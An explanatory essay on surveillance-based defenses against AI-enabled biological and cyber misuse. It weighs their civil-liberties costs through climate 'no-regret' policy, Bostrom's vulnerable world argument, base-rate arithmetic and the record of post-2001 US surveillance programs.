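# Surveillance as a Defense Against AI Misuse: Its Costs to Civil Liberties and Distributed Power

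## What are surveillance-heavy defenses, and why are they called no-regret?

A surveillance-heavy defense protects people by collecting information about many of them, most of whom nobody suspects of anything. Security cameras in a railway station are one example, and a bank's automatic review of every customer transfer is another. A hospital's backup generator is also a protection, but it collects no information about anyone. In the debate about AI, the term covers measures against people who would misuse advanced AI, for example to make a biological weapon or break into a water utility's computers.

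Plans for protecting society from AI misuse often include four kinds of surveillance-heavy defenses: biosurveillance, network monitoring, identity verification and content scanning. Advocates often present them as early steps that a country would be glad to have taken whatever happens next. Such steps are usually called "no-regret," a term from climate policy.

### The four families

Biosurveillance is the continuous collection of biological or health data to detect outbreaks early. In the simplest case, a technician tests sewage from a city's treatment plant for traces of a virus that residents have shed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, such tests could detect the virus four to seven days before the matching surge in clinical cases, according to *Deterrence by Resilience*, a biosecurity plan from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). Most of this testing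 looks for known germs. Planners now want to add metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can therefore reveal a germ that nobody has a test for.

The misuse in question is an attacker using AI to help obtain or design a pathogen. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons with access to a leading AI model.

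Network monitoring means watching computer traffic and activity logs for signs of intrusion. A water utility's security software might raise an alarm when a billing clerk's account connects to the pump controls at three in the morning. The software can detect this from metadata, which is data about a communication (who, when, from where) without its content, so it does not need to read the clerk's email. The threat here is AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster and more cheaply than human hackers. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned on 27 August 2026 that organizations had only months to prepare for such attacks.

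Identity verification is often a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which requires a supplier to establish who a customer is before serving them. For example, a company that makes DNA to order would confirm that a buyer works at a real laboratory before shipping anything. An attacker who gets a recipe from an AI model still needs the material, and the supplier can refuse to sell it. One Belfer Center proposal would require customer verification for every synthetic DNA or RNA order longer than 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of genetic code), and would make buyers of sensitive laboratory equipment register as its owners. AI companies can also verify customers before granting access to their most capable models.

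Content scanning automatically checks messages, files or AI conversations for forbidden material. For example, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) might flag a chatbot user who asks for working ransomware. It will also produce some false positives, which are flags on innocent people, such as a teacher preparing a class on computer security.

### A phrase from climate policy

By the mid-1990s, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was using the term "no regrets" when discussing emissions cuts. Its 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change defined no-regrets measures as those whose benefits equal or exceed their cost to society, even without counting the benefit of slowing climate change. It also called them "measures worth doing anyway." Better insulation that pays for itself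 in lower fuel bills would qualify.

Planners then applied the phrase to adaptation, which means preparing for a changed climate. UKCIP's *Identifying adaptation options* (2007), a British guide for public bodies and companies, gives the standard pair of definitions. A no-regrets option delivers net benefits whatever the extent of future climate change, as when a water company fixes its leaking pipes. A low-regrets option has relatively low costs, but most of its benefit arrives only if the climate does change. The guide's example is a building with room for bigger drains and stronger ventilation later on. For AI, a no-regret measure is worth having in every future that planners consider, even if the feared threat never comes. Calling a measure low-regret is a much weaker claim, because it means only that little would be lost if the threat never came.

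Later definitions differ over what other conditions a measure must meet. *Examples of 'no-regret', 'low-regret' and 'win-win' adaptation actions*, from the Scottish research center ClimateXChange, adds that a no-regret action must involve no hard trade-offs with other policy objectives. Definitions usually treated reversibility as a separate virtue. Hallegatte's *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009) lists no-regret strategies and reversible options as separate methods for deciding under uncertainty, and the Canadian advisory report *Degrees of Change* likewise puts its advice to choose reversible strategies under a separate heading. Under these older definitions, a measure can count as no-regret and still be very hard to undo.

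Monitoring was among the early no-regret measures. UKCIP counted building "adaptive capacity" as a no-regrets activity and included data collection and monitoring under that heading. Its examples, none of which involved watching people, were temperature records, the condition of the Thames estuary, coastal flood risk, and volunteers' observations of seasonal changes in nature.

The idea of adaptation reached AI policy in 2024, when *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues) drew a parallel with climate policy. Restricting what AI models can do, or who can use them, resembles cutting emissions because it addresses the problem at its source. Adaptation takes the spread of AI as given and reduces the resulting harm. Bernardi and colleagues called a society's capacity to adapt its "resilience," the word that most later plans use. They expected restrictions to become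 less effective over time, because the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling and because users can cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier taken a related worry much further and argued for very wide surveillance.

Bernardi and colleagues sorted adaptations by the point at which they interrupt the harm. Take a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff addresses harder to find (avoidance), train employees to spot the fakes (defense), or plant false documents on its servers so that a thief gets worthless information (remedy). Their examples include surveillance-heavy measures, such as "proof of humanity" for people who open social media accounts and better detection of intrusions into critical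 infrastructure. They also include backup power for hospitals and rerunning a corrupted election, neither of which requires watching anyone. Bernardi and colleagues used the examples to illustrate their framework and made no claim about their merits.

Others have since applied the no-regret test to AI, by name or in substance. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the American policy institute RAND, asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies today whether or not a new risk materializes. *AI Preparedness*, by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, picks twenty policy options for Europe that should perform well across five AI futures. Other RAND researchers look for models of AI resilience in civil defense and in the preparations against terrorism after 11 September 2001.

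### The resilience plans of 2026

In 2026, resilience became a funded program. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), published in May, contains the proceedings of a workshop held by RAND and Helena, an organization that works on biosecurity among other problems. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, followed in July with a statement, *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026). The plans from OpenAI, its affiliated foundation and the Belfer Center are more detailed, and they differ sharply in how much attention they give to how the monitoring itself might be misused.

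OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, describes tiers of access to models with strong hacking skills, on the principle that "the more powerful or permissive the capability, the stronger the vetting." Users in the higher tiers face identity verification, legal attestations and monitoring. For general users, the company runs classifiers that look for abuse. It also carries out "offline monitoring," in which it reviews past activity and compares possible misuse with intelligence about known attackers. The same customer can face both an identity check and a content scan. The plan mentions privacy in a single clause, which says the company wants a framework that "preserves privacy where appropriate" while it can still detect misuse. It does not discuss what could go wrong if someone used the monitoring for other purposes.

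OpenAI's biological plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), came two months later. It proposes early-warning systems that use metagenomic sequencing and combine "clinical, genomic, agricultural, environmental, and open-source indicators." OpenAI promises strong data protections for government users of its models and prefers partners who can protect sensitive data. The plan does not mention the use of health data against the people the data describes.

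Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit affiliated with OpenAI, announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. The program covers biological resilience, cyber resilience, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The biological part includes improving the ability to "identify and track novel outbreaks early," along with indoor air cleaning and protective equipment. Zaremba does not mention privacy.

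The companies' open letter of August doesn't either. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks AI developers to make "agentic identities" traceable and to share best practices in continuous monitoring. These identities belong to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, but tracing an agent may well lead back to its user. The letter mentions power in half a sentence, saying that "no single company should control the future."

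Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a nationwide system of sewage and genomic monitoring. They treat public trust as an operational requirement, since towns that distrust the system will refuse to take part. They would bar police, immigration authorities, employers and insurers from using the data unless a statute explicitly allows it, so a future legislature could still permit these uses. They also call for limits on how long data is kept, logs of who accesses it, and an independent advisory body. But they want early signals to reach national-security officials, and they accept that officials may classify some of the data under independent oversight.

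The term "biosurveillance" is itself contested. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write "biological monitoring system" instead, because of what they call misinformation and misperceptions around the word "surveillance." The experts interviewed for Axios' *Don't fear AI-driven "biosurveillance," experts say* (2024) agreed that the label repels people and hoped to replace it with "biosafety" or "bio transparency." Renaming a measure doesn't change the data it collects, so it helps to describe measures in a way that doesn't depend on what their sponsors call them.

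### A scale from mild to intrusive

Measures within one family can differ more than measures from different families. Helena, for example, has described a biosurveillance system that would combine environmental samples with data on people's movements, under careful governance. A jar of sewage and a record of where people travel have little in common except their purpose. Four questions bring out the difference:

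1. Does the measure observe an environment, a transaction or a person?
2. Who holds the data?
3. How long do they keep it?
4. Can the data single someone out?

A surveillance measure is mild if it observes an environment, leaves its data with a body that has little power over the people concerned, deletes the data soon and cannot identify anyone. It becomes more intrusive as it departs from any of these conditions.

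Pooled sewage sampling is one of the milder surveillance-heavy defenses. The US wastewater monitoring system covers about 47 percent of the population, mostly through large urban plants that each serve hundreds of thousands or millions of people. The samples come from the environment, and public health agencies and their laboratories hold the results. A laboratory that tests only for a known virus learns how much of it the city is shedding but nothing about any resident, so the length of storage matters little.

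The same sample poses a greater privacy risk if it comes from fewer people or if laboratories use metagenomic sequencing. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn that the risk rises when officials sample a single building, campus, prison or ship, where a positive result points to a small group. Metagenomic sequencing reads human DNA along with everything else in the sample, so they would require laboratories to remove human genetic material before sequencing where feasible, and again with software afterwards. They would also strictly limit how long anyone may keep the raw data.

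A passport check is near the other end. Suppose an AI company asks a user to photograph a passport before it unlocks a more capable model. The check observes a person. The company or a contractor holds the data, and a court may be able to order either of them to hand it over. They could keep it for seconds or for years, depending on the company's policy and the law. The purpose of the check is to single someone out, which answers the fourth question. If the company also stores the user's conversations, the passport links all of them to a legal name.

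The four answers do not add up to a score. A passport image that the company deletes within a minute does better on the third question than raw sewage sequences that a laboratory keeps for a decade. The answers also do not show how much protection a measure provides, so any numerical test of whether a measure is low-regret has to include that separately.

### Terms for the costs

Civil liberties are freedoms that the law protects from state interference, such as privacy, free expression, free association and fair legal process. They allow a person in a free country to attend a lawful protest without first giving the police their name.

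Power is distributed when no single government, company or office can control the others without their cooperation. For instance, a police chief who wants a newspaper's phone records must convince a judge, who can refuse.

Mission creep, or function creep, is the use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one that justified it. For example, a health agency that samples sewage for viruses might start giving the police readings of drug residues.

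A system is locked in when removing it would be too expensive or disruptive. For example, if banks, hospitals and tax offices all rely on one identity database, a government cannot switch it off without disrupting them all. Long survival alone does not prove lock-in. BioWatch, a US network of about 600 air samplers, has run since 2003 and played no part in detecting COVID-19, which it was not built to find. To call it locked in, one would also have to show that closing it would be too expensive or disruptive.

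A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they may be watched. For example, a biology student might stop asking a chatbot about viruses for fear that a scanner will flag the questions. The effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do.

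## How strong is the case for watching more people as dangerous capabilities spread?

Debates about surveillance usually weigh privacy against protection from ordinary crime and terrorism. A more far-reaching argument for surveillance is that a future invention might let one person, or a handful of people, kill millions. An arrest afterwards would come too late, so the police would have to stop every attempt in advance. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the fullest version of this argument, and it concerns disasters far larger than the attacks of 11 September 2001.

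Most of Bostrom's examples come from nuclear physics and biology, but the reasoning applies wherever a dangerous skill spreads. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, considers the same question for a world where many people, including terrorists, have advanced AI. It is pessimistic that defensive technology can block every kind of mass-casualty weapon. It suggests that surveillance may prevent some of the harm, but treats the conditions under which this could work as an open question.

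### The vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

His main example is an alternative history of the 1930s in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. In the alternative history, physicists could not keep the method secret for long, and no government could confiscate all the glass and metal. Sooner or later people would start destroying cities.

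The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

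- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

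Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they number more than one person in a million. Some would act from ideological hatred, revenge, or delusion, some as part of an extortion plot, and some just to see what would happen.

The danger depends on how many people are both willing and able to attack. Suppose one person in a million is willing, and skill and motive are unrelated. The expected number of attackers is then 0.01 if 10,000 people can make a given weapon, and 100 if 100 million people can. An AI model that coaches novices through difficult laboratory work could therefore increase the number of attackers without changing anyone's motives.

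The number of attackers a civilization can survive depends on how destructive their weapon is. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization would fall within a few years.

He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

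### Why restriction and deterrence fall short

Bostrom considers a complete halt to invention unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. He thinks it makes more sense to slow particular lines of research, such as enriching uranium with lasers. But a delay gives lasting protection only if a defense is developed in the meantime. Bernardi and colleagues argued that restrictions on AI models have a similar limit.

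Secrecy is also a weak defense, because other scientists can rediscover what the first ones hid. Controls on materials work for plutonium but not for something as common as glass. Deterrence fails against people who don't fear punishment, and the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, includes some of them. Arresting them after an attack would be too late to save the cities they had destroyed.

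Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. It might be one, a thousand, or a million. Suppose each factor of ten in that range is equally likely. Halving the number of attackers is a change of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a factor of ten. That is 5 percent of the possibilities if the range covers six factors of ten, and 10 percent if it covers three.

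Bostrom concludes that a general solution needs both policing that stops attacks before they happen and global governance strong enough to restrain states. Surveillance mainly helps with the policing. It may do nothing to stop a government that has reasons to launch a nuclear first strike, and it could even make matters worse, because tight control at home has helped states wage large wars.

If one release anywhere could start a pandemic that kills billions, every state would have to monitor its citizens. A state that declined because its constitution protects privacy would be, in Bostrom's words, "a delinquent member of the international community." He also notes that the argument doesn't rule out a single dominant superpower imposing this monitoring on everyone else. In its strongest form, the argument conflicts with distributed power as well as with privacy.

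### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station," where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. Encrypting messages doesn't hide them, because the cameras can see what people type.

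The Orwellian names are deliberate. In the sketch, software also blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse.

Bostrom says that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP if it cost around $140 per person per year. In 2019, that was true only with GDP measured at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. Covering 7.7 billion people would have cost about $1.08 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2019 at $140.6 trillion at purchasing power parity and $88.5 trillion at market exchange rates, so the system would have cost 0.8 percent of GDP on the first measure and 1.2 percent on the second. On the IMF's projections for 2026, $140 each for 8.3 billion people is less than 1 percent on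 both measures, at about 0.5 percent of GDP at purchasing power parity and 0.9 percent at market exchange rates.

Bostrom assumes the $140 figure, though, and does not work out what the tags, data centers and officers would cost. He also suggests that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many forms of crime, if it "works as advertised."

He does not recommend building it. He calls his argument a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, and says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He reaches no overall verdict, and he says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance because he considers them well known.

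Many readers have missed this. An Oxford student newspaper ran the story as *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* (Cherwell, 2019). In the same article, the professor explained that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and acknowledged "huge downsides and indeed massive risks." The misreading is understandable, because the paper's opening summary for policymakers says that a general defense against such inventions would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance." That sentence describes what a complete defense would require but leaves open whether it would be worth having.

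The argument also supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, not a system for catching tax evaders or identifying protesters.

### Build it early or wait?

Someone who accepts all this could still prefer to wait until a specific threat appears. Bostrom has two arguments against waiting.

The first is that a surveillance system takes many years to build, while governments might have only days of warning. He imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes an article in *Science*, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments would need intense control almost at once, and it would be too late to start designing it. Building political support also takes time. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited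 disarmament.

This argument is strongest for a weapon that anyone can make immediately from common materials. Bostrom himself expects that some dangerous technologies will at first require experts and special equipment. In those cases, closer screening of staff at a few laboratories might reduce the risk for several years, giving governments time to prepare broader measures.

The second argument is that a surveillance system built carefully in a calm period might prevent a worse one. After a disaster, a frightened government might rush to build a system with few safeguards. If the earlier project prevented this, Bostrom argues, it could reduce the risk of totalitarianism.

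This works only if a panicked government is satisfied with the careful system and leaves its safeguards alone. It might remove the safeguards and keep the cameras. Bostrom offers no historical case for the second argument, and he mentions in a footnote that a well-run system might have the opposite effect by inspiring others to build systems without the same democratic safeguards.

As a compromise, he considers building the capability in advance and holding most of it in reserve. But he acknowledges that "developing a system for turnkey totalitarianism means incurring a risk," even if its builders never intend to turn the key. He quotes a warning by Sanchez (2013) about cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and would be a powerful tool for anyone who later wanted to use it against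 the public, whether from panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment.

Bostrom suggests reducing the risk through structured transparency, which would reveal only the information needed for a legitimate purpose, and only with several parties' consent. He leaves open how likely this is to work in practice. He also says that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to protect civilization from destruction.

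### The arithmetic of rare plotters

Any system that searches a large population for very rare people will mostly flag the wrong ones. If one person in a million is an active plotter, the figure Bostrom uses, there are 8,000 among 8 billion people. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. These rates are illustrative and do not describe any real scanner.

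The system finds 7,920 plotters, but it also flags about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every plotter it finds. A flagged person therefore has about a 0.1 percent chance of being a plotter.

Bostrom predicts that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, if this would prevent another attack. To reach that ratio, the system in the example would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate above.

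The Panopticon would check people continuously, not just once as the calculation assumes, so it would produce more false flags. If it wrongly flagged a random 0.1 percent of people every day, about 31 percent of humanity would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as microbiologists and keen home brewers.

Two changes can improve the odds a great deal:

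| Design | Plotters found | Innocents flagged | Innocents per plotter found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 0.1% false positives | 7,920 | 8,000,000 | about 1,000 |
| Everyone, 0.01% false positives | 7,920 | 800,000 | about 100 |
| Everyone, 0.1% false positives, then a second check | 7,841 | 80,000 | about 10 |
| 10 million people, 1,000 of them plotters, 0.1% false positives | 990 | 10,000 | about 10 |

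The third row adds a follow-up check that correctly confirms 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the innocent people. The follow-up has to use different evidence from the first check. If both flag people for buying a fermenter, the same home brewer will fail both. Eight million people would still have to undergo the follow-up, which might mean a phone call or a search of their home.

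The last row narrows the target group, for example to people who buy certain laboratory equipment. Narrowing always reduces the number of innocent people flagged, but it improves the ratio of innocent people to plotters only if plotters are more common in the group than elsewhere. The example assumes that one in 10,000 people in the group is a plotter. At the general rate of one in a million, the group would contain ten plotters, and the system would still flag about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter it found.

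Bostrom's footnotes contain several ideas of this kind. Only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags. A hundred randomly chosen citizens could watch an anonymized recording and vote on whether it deserves investigation. When the evidence against a suspect is weak, officials could stop them from buying dangerous equipment instead of locking them up. This would leave the error rate unchanged but make each error far less harmful.

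The plotters the system misses are a harder problem. At 99 percent detection, 80 of the 8,000 escape. The system succeeds if civilization can survive 80 attacks but not 8,000, and fails if one attack is enough to destroy it. For the most destructive and accessible technologies, Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, call even one undetected person "completely unacceptable." The system would have to detect more than 99.98 percent of plotters to bring the expected number missed below one. With a given detection technology, catching more plotters generally means flagging people on weaker evidence, which produces more false positives. The case for surveillance is therefore strongest for the worst threats, but surveillance is also least likely to stop those threats completely.

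### What critics reply

Nobody knows how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis," on which humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He takes the vulnerable world seriously but thinks people's views on it depend heavily on their training. A physicist who has studied chain reactions may expect nasty surprises from nature, while an economist may not. Ordinary empirical tests cannot settle the question because it concerns technologies nobody has invented. If the case for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, this uncertainty makes it hard to say how much liberty that case could justify giving up.

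Nielsen doubts that the Panopticon's benefits would outweigh its harms, and cites the Stasi and the KGB. He suspects there are other solutions but does not name any. Still, he asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning a system with very strong guarantees that it protects today's freedoms while detecting catastrophic threats. He finds some encouragement in how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. This is only an impression of how these organizations have behaved so far, and a standby system would have to remain safe under future governments as well.

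Other defenses could provide some of the same protection. Good vaccines, protective equipment and clean indoor air would make an engineered pathogen less deadly without monitoring anyone. Nielsen points out that whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. But a vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker needs only one release. A defender of Bostrom can also answer that his argument concerns technologies that devastate civilization by default, so a world with good enough vaccines does not have that vulnerability. This answer keeps Bostrom's argument consistent, but it also implies that better defenses weaken the case for surveillance by making a vulnerable world less likely.

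The gravest objection is that the surveillance state could itself cause a catastrophe. Governments have carried out some of the largest mass killings in history against their own populations. A government that can find every hidden plotter can also find everyone organizing to remove it, and it might not use that power only against plotters. Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. In a footnote, he imagines rulers whose AI police could suppress any resistance. Fear of revolt would no longer restrain these rulers from mass murder, though he adds that they might also have less reason to kill. He does not estimate how likely any of this is, so his argument cannot show that surveillance would reduce the total risk of catastrophe.

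The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance may create some of the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, loses faith in humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization if they could. If so, growing surveillance could produce more potential attackers, who would then seem to justify more surveillance.

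His main illustration is fictional, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. If halving the apocalyptic residual does little to reduce the chance of devastation, then by the same reasoning doubling it would add only 5 or 10 percent to that chance. But it would also double the number of plotters missed by a system with a fixed detection rate.

Ćirković would rather identify dangerous technologies in advance. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that would show which lines of research lead to black balls. He admits that critics may find the task impossibly complex, but argues that people have often declared feasible technologies impossible. The map could help researchers avoid dangers, but it could also help attackers find them. He presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and defends Bostrom against some other critics. On his reading,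 the measures Bostrom discusses increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat.

### Partial measures

Bostrom suggests starting with partial solutions in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. For biotechnology, he lists better tracking of key materials and equipment, monitoring of scientists in laboratories, background checks for some staff, and stricter know-your-customer rules for suppliers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that synthesis machines need not be sold to just anyone. He also favors outbreak monitoring and measures that require no surveillance, such as better air filters.

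Several of these ideas reappear in the resilience plans of 2026. They affect far fewer people than the Panopticon would, and a mistake may only delay a customer's order. But Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may work only for a time. Checking customers who order DNA, for example, would do nothing against a weapon made from household materials. Supporters of the check therefore have to show how many dangerous orders it would stop and how easily an attacker could get the same material elsewhere, rather than justify it by the full value of saving civilization.

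## What did the surveillance built after 11 September 2001 achieve, and what became of it?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States gave its police and intelligence agencies new powers to find a few hidden plotters. Catching rare misusers of AI by monitoring large groups is a similar problem, and more than twenty years of results from the American powers are now available.

Official figures or reviews exist for three of these powers. The bulk collection of telephone records produced almost nothing of value, and Congress ended it. Section 702, which covers foreigners' messages, produced much more intelligence but also let the FBI search for Americans' messages without a warrant. Congress wrote delayed-notice search warrants into an anti-terrorism law, but police have used them mostly in drug cases.

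### Bulk telephone records

Phone companies record which number called which, when, and for how long. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the main anti-terrorism law passed in October 2001, let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, the National Security Agency (NSA) used secret court orders under this section to collect nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies. It kept each record for five years.

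The records did not include what people said. Analysts started from a "seed," a phone number they linked to terrorism, and looked up the numbers in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers. They wanted to find unknown associates of known suspects, especially inside the United States. If a seed in Yemen had called a phone in Ohio, for example, the FBI could look into that phone's owner.

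The public learned of the program in June 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. That December, President Obama's review group concluded that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks," according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, said that even after classified briefings it knew of no case in which the phone records had changed the outcome of an investigation into a threat against the country. The journalist Perez (2014) reported that the Board knew of only one terrorist whom the program had helped to identify in seven years, and that it believed investigators would have found that suspect anyway.

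The Board's majority also concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program. Two of the five members disagreed with the report's conclusions, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*.

The Board had no power to enforce its recommendations. A year later, its own assessment still listed the first of them, ending the program, as "not implemented" (Common Dreams, 2015). In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the bulk collection. The section was also about to expire under a sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress had to act, and in June it passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection and replaced it with a narrower program.

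Under the new program, the phone companies kept the records. The NSA needed a court order for each seed number, based on a reasonable suspicion that the number was linked to international terrorism. The companies then handed over the call records of the seed and of every number in contact with it. Even with these limits, 14 court orders in 2018 produced 434 million records on more than 19 million phone numbers, according to a 2020 review by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The total includes duplicates, but the orders still averaged about 1.4 million phone numbers each.

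Two steps can produce such numbers. If a seed has been in contact with 100 phones, and each of those with 100 others, the order covers up to 10,000 phones. One telemarketer among the first 100 could add many thousands more.

The program produced little new intelligence. From 2015 to 2019 the NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports that drew on these records, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have, according to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020). After one report, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. After the other, it opened a foreign intelligence investigation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the program cost more than $100 million over three years. The program also had data errors and compliance problems that kept recurring despite the NSA's attempts to fix them.

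The NSA suspended the program in 2019 and deleted the records. The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to renew the legal authority permanently, as the trade publication FCW reported. Congress let it expire in March 2020.

The rest of Section 215 became narrower on the same date, but the government can still use the expired Patriot Act version for investigations that began before 15 March 2020, or for offenses that began or occurred before then. In 2025 the government collected 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers through business-records orders, up from 63,260 in 2024, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies. The office identified no orders under the narrower rules for newer investigations, so all of these identifiers came through the exception for older cases.

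### What a count of leads can miss

A 2014 study by New America, a Washington think tank, examined what had started the investigations of people charged in the United States with jihadist terrorism since 2001. Most began with traditional methods, such as an informant, a tip from a relative or neighbor, or ordinary intelligence work. The bulk phone records played a minimal part.

Intelligence officials replied that such counts do not show how leads combine. Suppose an informant names a man, his phone records connect him to a second man, and an intercepted email then shows what the two are planning. A researcher who asks what started the case will credit the informant alone, although the police might not have stopped the plot without the phone records.

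A search that finds nothing can also be useful, though it would not appear on a list of foiled plots. ODNI points out that an empty result may show that a suspected person is not of concern, so investigators can spend their time elsewhere. In its example, an analyst learns that a woman who shares a terrorist's name and travel pattern is someone else.

This is a fair criticism of New America's method, but it applies less to the Board's finding. The Board looked at whether phone records had made any concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation, not only at whether they had started it, and it could read classified files. If the records had often supplied the missing piece, some of those cases should have turned up over seven years.

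Neither review could measure deterrence. Some plotters may have avoided telephones because they feared that the NSA was listening, and this would have slowed them down without leaving a trace in the files. But the program itself could not have had that effect until Snowden revealed it, because it was secret.

### Section 702

In 2008 Congress enacted Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which gave a legal basis to a kind of interception that President Bush had first ordered in secret after the attacks. The law lets agencies obtain the content of calls, emails and other messages from American communications companies, as long as the target is a foreigner they reasonably believe to be abroad. A special court reviews the categories of intelligence and the agencies' procedures once a year, but the agencies do not need a warrant for each target.

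Under Section 702, the agencies must choose their targets individually, for instance by listing the email address of a suspected arms dealer abroad. It is therefore much more selective than the bulk phone program, though still very large. The estimated number of targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025.

The Oversight Board was far more favorable to Section 702 than to the phone records program. In July 2014 it concluded that Section 702 had helped the government discover previously unknown terrorists and plots, and it recommended tightening the program's rules rather than ending it. The Board again called the program valuable in 2023, although a majority wanted a judge to approve searches for Americans' messages.

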